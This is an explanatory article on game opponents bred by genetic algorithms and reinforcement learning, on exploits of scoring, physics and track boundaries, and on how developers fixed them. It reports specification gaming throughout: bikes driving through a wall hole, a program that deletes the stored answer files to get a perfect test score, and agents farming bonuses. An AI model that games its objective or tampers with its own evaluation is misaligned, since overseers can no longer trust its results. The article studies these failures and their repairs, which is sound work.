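# Game opponents bred by genetic algorithms that exploit physics and boundaries, and how developers fixed them

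## How a genetic algorithm breeds a game opponent, and where exploits enter

A genetic algorithm is a search method that works much like animal breeding. It scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best, makes new candidates by mixing and randomly changing the ones it kept, and repeats. Researchers and game developers have used it to produce computer-controlled opponents such as racing drivers, robot soldiers and board-game players. Its appeal is that they only have to write a program that measures how well an opponent did, instead of specifying how to drive or fight well.

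Bred opponents sometimes develop exploits because of that measurement. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well in a way the designer did not intend, such as a car collecting points through a wall, a soldier walking up a wall, or a program winning because its rival has crashed.

### The loop on a small racetrack

A small experiment at the University of Essex in the mid-2000s shows the steps. In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas bred drivers for a simulated radio-controlled car. The track measures 400 by 300 pixels and copies the shape of a real track for toy cars about 17 centimetres long. A simulator computes the car's movement in short time steps. At each step, the driver issues one of nine commands, which combine forward, backward or no power with steering left, right or straight ahead.

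In most of the experiments, the driver is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers (weights) that turns inputs such as the car's speed into a command. The list of weights is the driver's genome, which the genetic algorithm copies and alters. The algorithm usually begins with random genomes. Togelius and Lucas instead began with 100 networks whose weights were all zero, which leaves the car standing still. Later random changes to the weights made the networks differ.

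Each candidate then gets a trial of 500 time steps, which a fitness function scores using five aim points spread around the track. A driver earns a point for each one it reaches in the correct, counter-clockwise order, plus a fraction for progress towards the next, so a score of 5 means about one lap.

In the next step, selection, the algorithm sorts the 100 drivers by score, deletes the worse half and replaces it with copies of the better half. Most genetic algorithms also perform crossover at this stage, which builds a child from pieces of two parents. If one parent has the weights (0.4, −1.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the other has (−0.3, 0.9, 0.2, −0.8), a cut in the middle gives a child with (0.4, −1.2, 0.2, −0.8). Crossover is meant to combine strengths, such as one parent's cornering and the other's speed on the straights. Togelius and Lucas left crossover out and relied on mutation, which adds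 a small random number to every weight. They exempted the two best drivers from mutation to avoid losing a good genome.

The loop then repeats with the new population. A hundred drivers over a hundred generations produce 10,000 scores, and no human watches most of the trials. The only design that learned to race properly was a network that received the distance to the walls and the direction of the next aim point from simulated sensors. For comparison, ten conference delegates who tried the game several times with a keyboard had an average best score of 11.86, a little over two laps.

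Researchers call this kind of breeding neuroevolution. A genetic algorithm sets the weights of a neural network, and in some versions its structure too. The usual way to train a network requires a known error for each output, which the computer uses to adjust each weight. Neuroevolution needs only the result at the end, so it can be used for a race, where nobody knows the right steering command at each time step.

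Fitness can also be measured against opponents that are themselves evolving. *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Yong and Miikkulainen, 2010) defines coevolution as evolving several individuals together so that their fitness evaluations interact. In the competitive form, one agent's loss is another's gain. A coevolved driver, for example, might earn its score by beating other drivers from the same population instead of by covering distance. This suits games because the opposition gets harder as the candidates improve, but anything that makes a rival lose also raises the score, including a defect in the rival.

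### Why the search finds exploits

Two of the less successful driver designs at Essex produced exploits. One had no information about the track, and its only changing input was the clock. In most runs the search still produced a driver that accelerated into the walls at the angle and speed needed to bounce the car a little more than halfway round the track. It held the same command for several hundred time steps at a time. When Togelius and Lucas varied the starting position and angle, this stopped working, and the cars ran in circles and scored barely above zero.

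The other design received the car's position, speed and orientation in track coordinates. Most runs ended with a score of around 3, but at least one passed 6. The fittest driver steered into the box in the centre of the track, where it could get close enough to the aim points on the left side to raise its score without ever going round the box's left wall.

Six points is about half of what the conference delegates scored, but it was enough. A candidate competes only with the rest of its population, and the other drivers were getting stuck on walls.

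Selection uses only the score. The designer wants good racing, but Togelius and Lucas remark that no objective measure of driving quality exists, so the score uses distance along the track instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures, compares mistaking such a measure for the goal to confusing a map with its territory. It also connects the mistake with Goodhart's law, named after an economist, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Goodhart had human institutions in mind. In a genetic algorithm, the pressure on the measure comes from sorting and copying, without anyone trying to cheat.

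If one random variation in 5,000 hits a gap between the score and the developer's intention, a run of 10,000 independent trials would hit the gap at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86 per cent. Real trials are not independent, since children resemble their parents, and this can make an exploit more likely. For example, a car that gains a tenth of a point by drifting towards the box leaves descendants that start nearer the box. Once an exploit outscores everything else, it also spreads fast. Under the Essex rule each survivor leaves two copies, so a single exploiting driver could fill a population of 100 in seven generations, provided mutation did not break the exploit.

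A random search tends to find first whatever many different genomes produce, which helps explain why it finds an exploit before it finds good driving. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task, and one of their examples shows how a simpler behaviour can arise from more genomes. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici bred the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small physical robots to see whether evolution would arrive at the textbook way of steering towards a lamp. Many robots instead approached the lamp by spinning in lopsided loops. A very large share of the possible weights produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part of the range. Spinning was not an exploit, since the robots did reach the lamp (and got stuck in corners less often). But the same reasoning applies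 to exploits, because holding the throttle open against a wall takes far less precision than cornering.

None of this requires a candidate to understand anything. Lehman and colleagues retell an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune bred networks to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by reversing the last reward it had received. It had no representation of the experimenter, the test or even the objects. The experimenters fixed the problem by shuffling the order.

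This is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term also covers such behaviour in reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts a single agent towards actions that earn more reward. In one of their examples, designers rewarded a boat in the racing game Coast Runners for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

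Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. This argument about search is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that more capable systems exploit loopholes more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report on the same problem in current AI models, found mixed results on that question.

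An exploit is a failure for a studio that wants a believable opponent, but it can be useful to other developers. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing a learning algorithm on a game may reasonably count a loophole as a success, since the algorithm found a way to score. Togelius and Lucas suggest that game companies could use an evolved driver to look for "sweet spots", simple but undesirable strategies that let a player beat the game, before customers find them.

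### Three places where the gap can lie

An opponent can score well without playing as the developer intended because of a flaw in the fitness function, in the simulator or at the boundary of the game. The distinction matters mostly for repairs, because the developer has to change different code in each case.

A faulty fitness function rewards the wrong thing. The scoring rule for the car in the box, for example, credited closeness to an aim point even with a wall in between. Another example comes from GenProg, a system that breeds repairs for broken software and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. The trial conditions also affect what the score measures. If the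 starting position or the order of mushrooms is fixed, a candidate that fits only those conditions gets full credit.

If a simulator computes the wrong physics, even a well-designed score can reward an event that could not happen in the world the designer meant to model. During the development of the game NERO, for example, robots walked up walls. Lehman and colleagues describe a clearer example from chemistry. William Punch and a group of physicists used a genetic algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' own well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked in return why the energy model had not caught the case. After a patch, the algorithm found another solution that scored extremely well but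 broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

A faulty boundary lets a candidate act outside the intended course, board or program. The bikes in Jet Moto did this by cutting across the course. In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to that candidate and all its peers. Comparing outputs was a sensible way to score a repair, but the candidates should not have had write access to the files that held the answers.

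Some cases fall under more than one heading. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a stored copy of a public list that Victoria Krakovna maintains, includes a creature that Jesús Higueras bred in 2015 to stick to a ceiling. It was scored on its average height during the run, and it used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds. Whether a case belongs under a heading can be tested by asking if correcting that part alone would have stopped the behaviour from raising the score. The ceiling creature belongs under all three, because a better measure than average height, correct physics, or a limit that kept it inside the room would each have been enough.

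Other writers classify exploits differently. Lehman and colleagues divide them into misspecified fitness functions and "unintended debugging", which covers bugs of every kind. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so they count a simulator bug as another wrong assumption by the designer. That is a fair account of who is responsible, but it is less useful to a programmer deciding whether to rewrite the score, the collision code or the edge of the map.

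### Where the stories come from

Much of the evidence about bred opponents is anecdotal, and two collections hold a large part of it. For one of them, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to their field's mailing lists, received more than 90 submissions, and selected 27 anecdotes as a "greatest hits". The resulting paper, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, has 53 co-authors because contributors were included. The accounts are first-hand, which is an improvement on the stories that had previously circulated by word of mouth at conferences, but they are still the experimenters' own accounts, some given two decades after the event. Not all of the anecdotes are about exploits. Eleven concern misdirected scores or bugs, and the other 16 describe legitimate solutions that surprised their makers or parallels with biology.

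Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started the other collection in 2018 with a post called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several existing lists into one spreadsheet and added a form for anyone to submit cases. An entry has to be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. The list opened with 30 examples and had around 60 by April 2020. Each row gives a short description, the authors, the original source and the person who pointed it out. The sources range from journal articles to YouTube videos and a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner. At least a dozen rows in the stored copy trace back to Lehman and colleagues, so a case that appears in both collections does not have two independent sources.

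Neither collection can show how often exploits occur, because a rate needs a count of all the runs and nobody submits a story about a run that worked as intended. There could be ninety submissions whether one run in ten goes wrong or one in ten thousand. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the stories alone cannot establish it, and the researchers suggest surveying practitioners to find out how often surprises happen.

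Exploits are also underreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that scientific papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiment, so an exploit that a researcher noticed and fixed along the way is left out. Ordinary papers that include such details are therefore useful. Togelius and Lucas, for example, mention in their comparison of driver designs that the clock-driven network learned to bounce off the walls in most runs. This gives a rough idea of how often the exploit appeared, but only for one design on one track.

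Commercial games are even less well documented. Togelius and Lucas assumed that studios had tried neural and evolutionary methods on racing games, but noted that none had published the work because it was commercially confidential.

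## Racers that cut across the course: Jet Moto and Trackmania

Jet Moto is a 1996 PlayStation game about racing hovering motorcycles. Jay Barnson described his attempt to use genetic algorithms for the game in a 2012 post on the blog Rampant Coyote, *Using Genetic Algorithms In Games*. GameBanshee's *Jay Barnson Interview* identifies him as a former senior programmer at SingleTrac, the studio that made Jet Moto. His account is one person's memory, and he is unsure of some details.

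### Through the wall in Jet Moto

Most racing games of the time built each track along a spline, a curve running the length of the road that the computer's drivers followed. Jet Moto had no spline. Its courses were open ground with checkpoints that racers had to pass in a fixed order, and they could take any route between them. The computer's riders also competed in the race, while in other games they were moving obstacles that set a pace. They therefore needed a good path round each course, and because the bikes handled differently, the best path for one would not suit another. Barnson was not looking forward to working out all these paths, so he decided to try a genetic algorithm, a technique he had read about.

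He set it up in a day, fairly early in development. The first bikes behaved more or less at random and didn't come close to finishing the race. Each run lasted at most three minutes, as far as he remembers, and the bikes with the biggest lead became parents. Once satisfied that the test worked, he left it running and went home for the night.

The next day he and his coworkers found the bikes driving through a wall. The track's collision surface had a hole, so collision detection, which stops objects from passing through each other, did not register the wall at that spot. The bikes went through, cut across the middle of the course, went back a little to touch the checkpoint, then turned round and carried on into the next lap. They still made some odd, unnecessary movements.

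The bikes passed every checkpoint in order, which was the course's only rule. The rule didn't restrict the route between checkpoints, and the score counted only the lead.

Barnson's team thought he had invented an amazing way to test for bugs automatically. He disagreed, because the method does not search a track exhaustively and a later test might never find the same hole. Another weakness is that once a population has found a hole that improves fitness, its descendants all use it, and there is little selection pressure to find a second.

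Barnson eventually dropped the idea and calculated the paths more traditionally. He does not give the hole as his reason, but he mentions that a bred path suits one situation, so a racer may be unable to adapt when something in the race changes. He also notes that a game needs entertaining opponents, which may not be the best at winning. He does not say whether anyone closed the hole, though a player might not have been able to use it anyway. According to the encyclopedia article *Jet Moto (video game)*, the PlayStation could run the full physics only for the player, and Barnson wrote a simpler version for the nineteen computer riders. If the bred bikes already used that version, the hole may have existed only for them.

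### What a cut is worth

On a hypothetical square course with 250 m sides and a checkpoint at the middle of each side, the road between checkpoints runs 125 m to the corner and 125 m after it, or 250 m in total. The straight line across the infield is √(125² + 125²), or about 177 m. A bike that cuts all four corners shortens its lap from 1,000 m to about 707 m.

At a steady 20 metres per second, a bike covers 3,600 m in a three-minute run. It reaches 14 checkpoints if it stays on the road and 20 if it takes every cut. A single hole shortens the lap to 927 m and lets the bike reach 15 checkpoints, which still puts it ahead of a bike that stays on the road.

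The same arithmetic shows why going back for the checkpoint was worthwhile. Suppose the bike comes out onto the road 20 m past it. The cut is then about 191 m long and the way back adds 20 m, for a total of about 211 m, still less than 250 m. Ignoring the time lost turning round, the detour saves time if the bike comes out less than about 42 m past the checkpoint.

### Three ways to remove the gain

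Closing the hole is the most direct fix. It stops this shortcut and keeps the course as open as its designers wanted. But the score would still reward driving through any other hole, and the developer would discover that hole only when a car in another run, or a customer, drove through it.

Adding checkpoints works even if the wall stays broken. With four more at the corners of the square, any two neighbouring checkpoints lie on the same straight, so the road is the shortest way between them and the lap is 1,000 m again.

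Bends are harder, because a straight line between two points on a curve is always shorter than the curve. On a circular road 1,000 m long, eight evenly spaced checkpoints still allow a lap of 974 m, with the racer cutting up to 12 m inside the center line. With sixteen checkpoints, the shortest lap is 994 m and the racer stays within about 3 m of the center line, which is normal racing on a road 8 m wide. The developer therefore needs enough checkpoints to keep the remaining cuts on the road, but each one removes some of the freedom that made Jet Moto unusual.

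The checkpoint itself can also be faulty. In Trackmania, a series of racing games built around time trials, a checkpoint's trigger is a flat surface that works from any direction, according to Trackmania Wiki's *Creating Waypoints*. In Trackmania Nations, the developer, Nadeo, incorrectly made the trigger of the finish blocks, so a car could set it off from underneath the road.

The third fix changes the progress measure, the rule that turns a racer's position into a distance completed. The developer draws a centre line along the road, finds the point on the line nearest to the bike, and counts the distance along the line up to that point. This change alone does not make cuts worthless. When a bike crosses the infield of the square course, the nearest point is at first on the side it has just left, and its progress rises to 62.5 m. Halfway across, the next side becomes nearer and the progress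 jumps to 187.5 m. At the next checkpoint the bike has credit for the full 250 m after driving 177 m, as before.

The measure therefore has to rule out jumps as well. For example, the developer can place points along the line and give credit only when the bike passes within 10 m of each one in order. The cutting bike then earns less than 15 m before it is too far from the line. It earns nothing more when it rejoins the road, because the next point it needs is still back near the first checkpoint. Unfortunately, a bike that a rival has knocked 20 m off the road also has to return to where it left before its progress counts again.

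Trackmania has no built-in measure of progress, according to *Measure of Progress*, a documentation page for one Trackmania training program. Users of the program record a reference line by driving the course once. This line can be wrong, so the page recommends looking at it before training. TrackMania RL, another training program, places points half a metre apart along its line and continues them for about 500 m beyond the finish, because the tracking could otherwise break when a car overshoots.

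Measuring progress along a centre line in Jet Moto would have meant drawing the spline the team had chosen not to use. Some designers keep this measure but subtract points for cutting corners, as *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) does in Gran Turismo 7.

Either a solid wall or a score that counted only distance along the road would have stopped the Jet Moto bikes from cutting across the course, so they exploited both a faulty boundary and a faulty score. I would close the hole either way if players could reach it, but only changing the score also deals with holes that nobody has found yet.

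### Yosh's hundred drivers

A Trackmania player and YouTuber known as Yosh also bred drivers with a genetic algorithm, in an experiment Hackaday reported in 2021. Each driver received its distance from the track walls and controlled the steering and the accelerator. Yosh started with 100 drivers and kept the ones that covered the longest distance in 13 seconds. Once they began to handle the first few corners, he scored them on their time to each checkpoint instead. After 100 generations, the best time on the test track was 23.48 seconds, about a fifth slower than the 19.63 seconds set by Trabadia, a talented human player.

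Distance is a sensible score for beginners because most of them never reach a checkpoint, so checkpoint times would not separate them. But a 13-second limit favours sprinting. A driver can enter a corner far too fast at the twelfth second and still get full credit for the distance, because the trial ends before the crash. Even the final driver needed more than 23 seconds to finish the course, so the first score could not select for any behaviour in roughly the second half of the course.

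How a car can exploit the score also depends on how distance is measured. A car scored on distance driven can do well by going round in fast circles, while one scored on progress along the road can gain by cutting across, as on the square course. Hackaday does not say which measure Yosh used.

Checkpoint times reward the whole course and heavily penalize a late crash. But they leave the route between checkpoints open, as in Jet Moto, and a driver that hits a wall loses only time. A car therefore scores better if bouncing off a wall gets it round a corner faster than steering would. Yosh planned to add feedback to the fitness function to keep the cars off the walls. Hackaday mentions no shortcut or physics bug in this experiment.

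### What later Trackmania agents learned

Genetic algorithms soon became rare in Trackmania. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of these projects up to early 2024, identifies Yosh's genetic algorithm as NEAT, a form of neuroevolution that changes a network's structure as well as its weights. It includes only one other evolved driver, by the programmer AndrejGobeX, who tried NEAT without much success and did better with reinforcement learning. Yosh also switched to reinforcement learning, and the projects TMRL, PedroAI, Bluemax666 and Linesight all used it. The earliest driver, from 2017, copied recordings of human play. In 2026 the training toolkit trackmaniarl offers several methods, all based on reinforcement learning.

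In choosing a reward, these trainers ran into the same questions about progress. TMRL, a framework by Yann Bouteiller and Edouard Geze, rewards raw speed in the older Trackmania Nations Forever. Its developers call this naive, since the quickest way round a track includes slowing down for sharp turns. Neinders makes the same objection in *Improving Trackmania Reinforcement Learning Performance*. For the 2020 game, TMRL divides one recorded drive into equally spaced points and rewards the car for the number it passes in each time step. The recorded drive can be slow as long as it follows the track.

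In at least one case, human players found shortcuts that the agent had missed. In 2023, Yosh presented a reinforcement-learning agent that he could not beat on any of its three training maps. None of the maps had checkpoints between the start and the finish, and according to Hall of Dreams, other players quickly found shortcuts on all three. Beating the agent without a shortcut was much harder. The professional commentator Wirtual needed more than ten hours on the simplest map to finish in 28.98 seconds, against the agent's 29.00.

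Such agents may stay on the road because the usual reward is for progress along a reference line. A car that turns off the line stops earning reward immediately, and any benefit comes only at the far end of the cut. Linesight's reward covers progress over the next seven seconds, so a shortcut that takes longer than that to help would count as a loss. Barnson's bikes got their score at the end of a run, after the cut had put them in front.

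Yosh's 2023 agent tended to smash into walls because this earned points in the short term (Shaw, 2023, *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can’t Be Beat*). Yosh made many small changes to his code until the agent stopped doing this. The next course was a massive maze without boundaries, according to GamesRadar+'s *It took 3 years to build an "unbeatable" racing AI*. He started the agent at random places on the map so that it would not concentrate on the first few turns, and it beat his time after about 35 hours of training.

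Yosh then caused a clearer exploit by adding a bonus. Good players use the neo-slide, a drift that keeps up the car's momentum in tight corners. It takes a precise sequence of steering and braking, and a bad attempt is slower than none, so the agent had no reason to keep practising it. Yosh gave it a large reward for every neo-slide, whether or not the slide helped. The agent learned the technique, but The Autopian's *how a youtuber spent years teaching ai how to beat him* recounts that it also snaked back and forth down the straights to collect more of the reward. Yosh removed the bonus once the agent had mastered the move, and the agent gradually gave up the slides that slowed it down and kept the useful ones.

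A bonus that stays in place can do more damage. *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)*, a document from TrackMania RL, a 2026 fork of Linesight, compares runs on A01, the first level of Trackmania Nations Forever. After four hours, an agent without bonuses had a best time of 24.53 seconds, while one that also earned a small bonus (0.01) for each of two kinds of slide had reached 24.94. The developers then gave a bonus ten times as large to an agent that could already drive the course, and it did not finish a single test race in nearly four hours. If sliding earned more reward than finishing, this was the same mistake as with the boat in Coast Runners, but the developers did not establish what the car was doing instead. They recommend setting the bonuses to zero or very low for anyone who wants the best time. Each setting had only one run, so the difference between the first two times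 could be partly luck.

Another approach is to train on human driving. Ju, Arenz and colleagues (2026), who work on race driving, write that an agent trained purely on reward may find effective but undesirable strategies, while one that strictly imitates people may not improve on them. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, combined the two in Trackmania. They recorded 25,000 frames of human play and had an AI model that interprets images judge whether the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. They then used the recordings to train an agent that could take instructions about all three. The instructions had a weak effect. The car spent 43 per cent of its time in the middle of the road when told to maximise this and 37 per cent when told to minimise it, while an agent that just copied the human driving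 spent 45 per cent there.

The best-documented physics bug in these projects was found by brute-force search rather than a genetic algorithm. In 2025 Yosh trained a reinforcement-learning agent to beat the A01 record of 23.79 seconds, and it reached 23.75, according to Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record*. He then added a program that held the best drift angle, which cut the time to 23.72. He also tried large numbers of inputs to look for oddities the agent had missed, and found a slightly misaligned seam in the road that can pop the car upwards, so that it starts the downhill jump earlier and carries more speed. Dexerto later credits the AI with this discovery, but the article itself describes the brute-force search finding it.

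A studio breeding opponents would probably have straightened the road, but Yosh wanted the fastest possible time, so he used the seam and got the run down to 23.64 seconds. Such runs do not compete with human records. Linesight, whose agent has beaten ten of twelve world records in the official campaign, labels all its runs as tool-assisted and forbids users to submit them to the official leaderboards.

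## Drivers penalised for leaving the track or hitting walls

The bikes in Jet Moto lost nothing by leaving the road, because their score counted only the lead. Other developers have added a penalty term to the fitness function, which subtracts points when a car leaves the track or hits something. This is easy to program if the software can detect when the car has left the road. But if a car gains more points from a crash than the penalty subtracts, the genetic algorithm keeps the car that crashes.

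### Matica Karts and IndyCar Series

Matica Karts was a free browser game of the late 2000s. Its two developers, Alex and Clare, recall in *The Making Of Matica Karts* that they spent months on it. According to Matica's website, they first wrote the computer's driver by hand. Each kart projected two "feeler" beams ahead 24 times a second, and steered and braked according to how far each beam reached before hitting an obstruction. A single kart got round the track very well but looked lifeless, and several karts together caused chaos. Karts knocked off the track by others missed part of the course, and karts that hit a stationary obstacle could not recover.

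The developers then turned to a genetic algorithm. They started with 100 drivers, each with random driving rules, and ran ten five-minute races of ten karts. A driver earned points for time on the track and for progress in the correct direction, with a bonus for faster progress. It lost points for going off the track or hitting an obstacle. Drivers with higher scores were more likely to become parents, and the algorithm applied crossover and mutation to the parents' rules to produce the next 100 drivers.

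Matica does not give the point values, which matter greatly in a score of this kind. Suppose a kart earns one point per second on the track and one per ten metres of progress, and loses 20 for each obstacle it hits. In five minutes, a kart that never moves scores 300. A beginner that covers 600 metres and hits eight obstacles scores 300 + 60 − 160, or 200, so selection favours the parked kart. If progress earns one point per metre instead, the beginner scores 740 and beats the parked kart. The penalty therefore has to be small compared with what a clumsy driver can earn by making progress.

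Racing in groups of ten also makes the score noisier, because a kart loses points when a rival pushes it into an obstacle. Matica reports that the karts improved from generation to generation and mentions no exploit.

Codemasters, a British games company, used a similar method for IndyCar Series (2003), but said much less about it. According to Spong's *Genetically developed racing drivers are gamers' opponents in Codemasters' "IndyCar Series"*, the developers began by racing very basic drivers against one another. Some crashed or drove in circles, while others stopped soon after setting off or never moved. The developers kept the best drivers and passed their parameters, which the publicity calls "AI genes", to a new batch. They repeated this until the drivers could race as well as real professionals.

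GameSpot's *IndyCar Series driver AI details* describes the same process, and Peter (2003), in *'IndyCar Series' (PC/XB/PS2)*, repeats much of Spong's text word for word. All three accounts come from one company announcement, and none explains how Codemasters scored the drivers. The company may have penalised crashes, but it could have eliminated the early failures without doing so, because a driver that stops or circles also loses on lap time. Those early drivers scored badly, so their behaviour was not an exploit. Codemasters supplemented the breeding with the tactics of real IndyCar drivers, added through "further modelling", and the game adjusted the opponents' skill to the player's.

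### What a crash costs in Carvatar

*Evolving the best driver using differential evolution* gives the actual numbers for Carvatar, a racing simulator Angelescu was writing. He wanted a driver with the best time and few wall hits. He bred five settings of a hand-written driver, including its top speed and how far ahead it looks, rather than a neural network. His method, differential evolution, is closely related to the genetic algorithm. It makes a child by taking one candidate's numbers, adding a fraction of the difference between two others, and mixing the result with the parent. Parents and children race in the same simulation, and a child replaces its parent if it scores higher.

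The fitness function has three parts:

fitness = −10 × crashes + 1000 × (1 / lap time) + 100 × distance

Suppose the lap time is in seconds and two cars cover the same distance. A clean lap of 20 seconds earns 1000/20, or 50 points. A car that crashes once needs more than 60 points from its lap time to beat this, so it must finish in less than about 16.7 seconds. On a longer track, a clean lap of 60 seconds earns 16.7 points, so a car that crashes once needs more than 26.7 points from its lap time and must finish in less than 37.5 seconds. In general, if a clean lap takes T seconds, a car that crashes once scores higher only if it finishes more than T²/(100 + T) seconds sooner.

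| Clean lap | Lap time at which one crash breaks even | Time the crash must save |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 9.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 20 s | 16.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 60 s | 37.5 s | 22.5 s |
| 100 s | 50.0 s | 50.0 s |

Bouncing off a wall at one corner saves about the same time whatever the length of the track. If it saves one second, the saving exceeds the penalty only on the ten-second track. The same penalty is therefore a weaker deterrent on short tracks than on long ones.

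A strong penalty can favour slow drivers over fast ones. On the long track, a car that finishes in 40 seconds with one light touch scores 25 − 10 = 15 points, while a car that takes 60 seconds without touching anything scores 16.7. The algorithm would keep the slower driver, which would make a dull opponent.

The time a crash must save to offset its penalty also falls as the car gets faster. On the 20-second track, the first crash has to save 3.3 seconds, but with the lap down to 16.7 seconds, a second crash has to save only another 2.4. A simpler rule would add a fixed time to the lap for each crash. With a three-second penalty, a crash would have to save more than three seconds on every track.

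All these figures depend on the unit of time, which Angelescu does not give. His program counts the length of a race in simulation ticks. If it also measured lap times in ticks, at 60 per second, a 20-second lap would earn only 0.83 points. A crash would then raise the score only if it cut the lap to about a second and a half, which would never happen in practice.

The unit of distance matters just as much for cars that do not finish, because each unit adds as much to the score as ten crashes subtract. If the unit were a metre, a car could hit the wall nine times to get one metre further and still score higher. This part of the score is labelled "distance left" in the code, but Angelescu describes it as the distance the car travelled. If the label were right, the score would reward cars for staying at the start. He does not report cars doing this or exploiting the crash penalty.

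### How to count a crash

Angelescu also doesn't say when the program counts a crash. A car that stays against a wall for four seconds might count as one crash, four crashes, or one crash per physics update. At 20 updates a second, the last rule would give 80 crashes, and Carvatar's weights would raise the penalty from 10 points to 800.

The choice also affects which kind of contact scores better. Suppose one car hits a wall at 15 metres per second and bounces off after a tenth of a second, while another touches the wall at one metre per second and slides along it for four seconds. Three plausible rules would penalise them very differently.

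| | 10 points per contact | 10 points per second of contact | 1 point per m/s of speed into the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rebound | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Long slide | 10 | 40 | 1 |

If the program penalises each contact, a car that has hit the wall can slide along it to the end of the bend without further penalty. A penalty for each second of contact discourages sliding but barely penalises a rebound, while a penalty for impact has the opposite weakness. A developer who wants to discourage both could penalise both impact and time on the wall.

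Contacts can also be hard to count. A sliding car can touch the wall many times, and a program that counts each touch would penalise it for a series of crashes. The developer can avoid this by treating touches less than, say, half a second apart as one, but then a car that keeps tapping the wall receives only one penalty.

Researchers often test drivers in The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS). *Formula RL* (2021) explains that TORCS computes damage each time a car hits a wall, in proportion to the force of the hit. That project trained its drivers by reinforcement learning and subtracted the damage from their reward.

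### Damage without a price in RARS

In *GP-RARS*, Shichel and Sipper (2011) left damage out of the score when they bred drivers for the Robot Auto Racing Simulator (RARS). RARS is an open-source game in which people program drivers to race each other. A car takes damage when it collides or drives off the track, and it breaks down when the damage reaches a critical level.

Shichel and Sipper used genetic programming, a form of genetic algorithm in which each genome is a small program. Each driver consisted of two formulas, one for speed and one for wheel angle. They bred 250 drivers for up to 255 generations on a copy of the Sepang circuit in Malaysia, with one car on the track at a time.

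They tried two ways of scoring. The first was the distance in feet that a car covered in 250 seconds of game time. The second compared drivers directly. If both completed the lap, the faster one won; if only one did, it won; and if neither did, the one that got further won. Under both rules, damage did not count against a driver unless the car broke down.

Over 100 laps of Sepang, the track the drivers were bred on, the best one averaged 159.8 seconds, against 160.9 for Vector, the fastest of the twelve human-written drivers in the comparison. The best driver bred with the distance score tied with Vector. On 16 other tracks, which they had not been bred on, the two bred drivers came second and third behind Vector.

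However, neither driver ever finished a race of many laps. Both took a little damage on every lap and broke down after a few. If each lap uses up 15 per cent of the damage a car can take, for example, the driver loses nothing in a one-lap trial but breaks down on the seventh lap of a race. Shichel and Sipper expected that breeding drivers in longer races would probably solve the problem. Damage would then affect selection without a penalty term, but each trial would take longer.

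Shichel and Sipper also entered the two drivers in three-lap races against other cars, where the drivers came first and fourth. Three laps were evidently too short for damage to ruin their results. Neither driver had any information about the cars around it, and Shichel and Sipper suggest that a "brutal drive-through strategy" is enough when damage doesn't matter. This strategy was a side effect of breeding the drivers alone, since ramming a rival had never affected their scores.

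Even without a penalty, the drivers responded to the edge of the road. The winner's formulas repeatedly divide the distance the car can travel before leaving the road by the car's speed, which gives the time left before it runs off. Shichel and Sipper had not supplied this quantity directly. It was useful because a car that leaves the road usually loses time.

The choice of track also affected what the drivers learned. In a further experiment, they bred drivers on a much simpler track. The best one lapped that track in 34.1 seconds, about a second faster than the Sepang champion, but it broke down before completing a lap of Sepang because it had learned to avoid only the mistakes that were penalised on the simpler track.

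### Ending the trial at the edge of the track

Another option is to stop the trial as soon as the car leaves the track. In Ebner and Tiede, in *Evolving Driving Controllers using Genetic Programming*, each driver for TORCS had 1,000 time steps on each of five tracks. Its score on a track was

f = d_max − d

where d is the distance it covered and d_max is the distance it could have covered at top speed. Lower scores were better, and the fitness was the average over the five tracks. TORCS reports the damage to the car, but Ebner and Tiede used it neither in the score nor as an input to the driver.

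Ending the trial when a car leaves the track discourages early mistakes much more than late ones, because the car loses only the distance it could still have covered. At 30 metres per second, a car that leaves with ten seconds remaining loses 300 metres, while one that leaves with one second remaining loses 30. The penalty falls to nothing at the end of the trial, as it did in Yosh's 13-second runs in Trackmania.

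The best driver in the first generation left one of the tracks after 66 metres. After 50 generations, the best driver covered 624 metres of the same track without leaving it. It kept to the middle of the road most of the time and braked slightly before it was about to drift away. It still could not compete with the more elaborate drivers people had written for TORCS.

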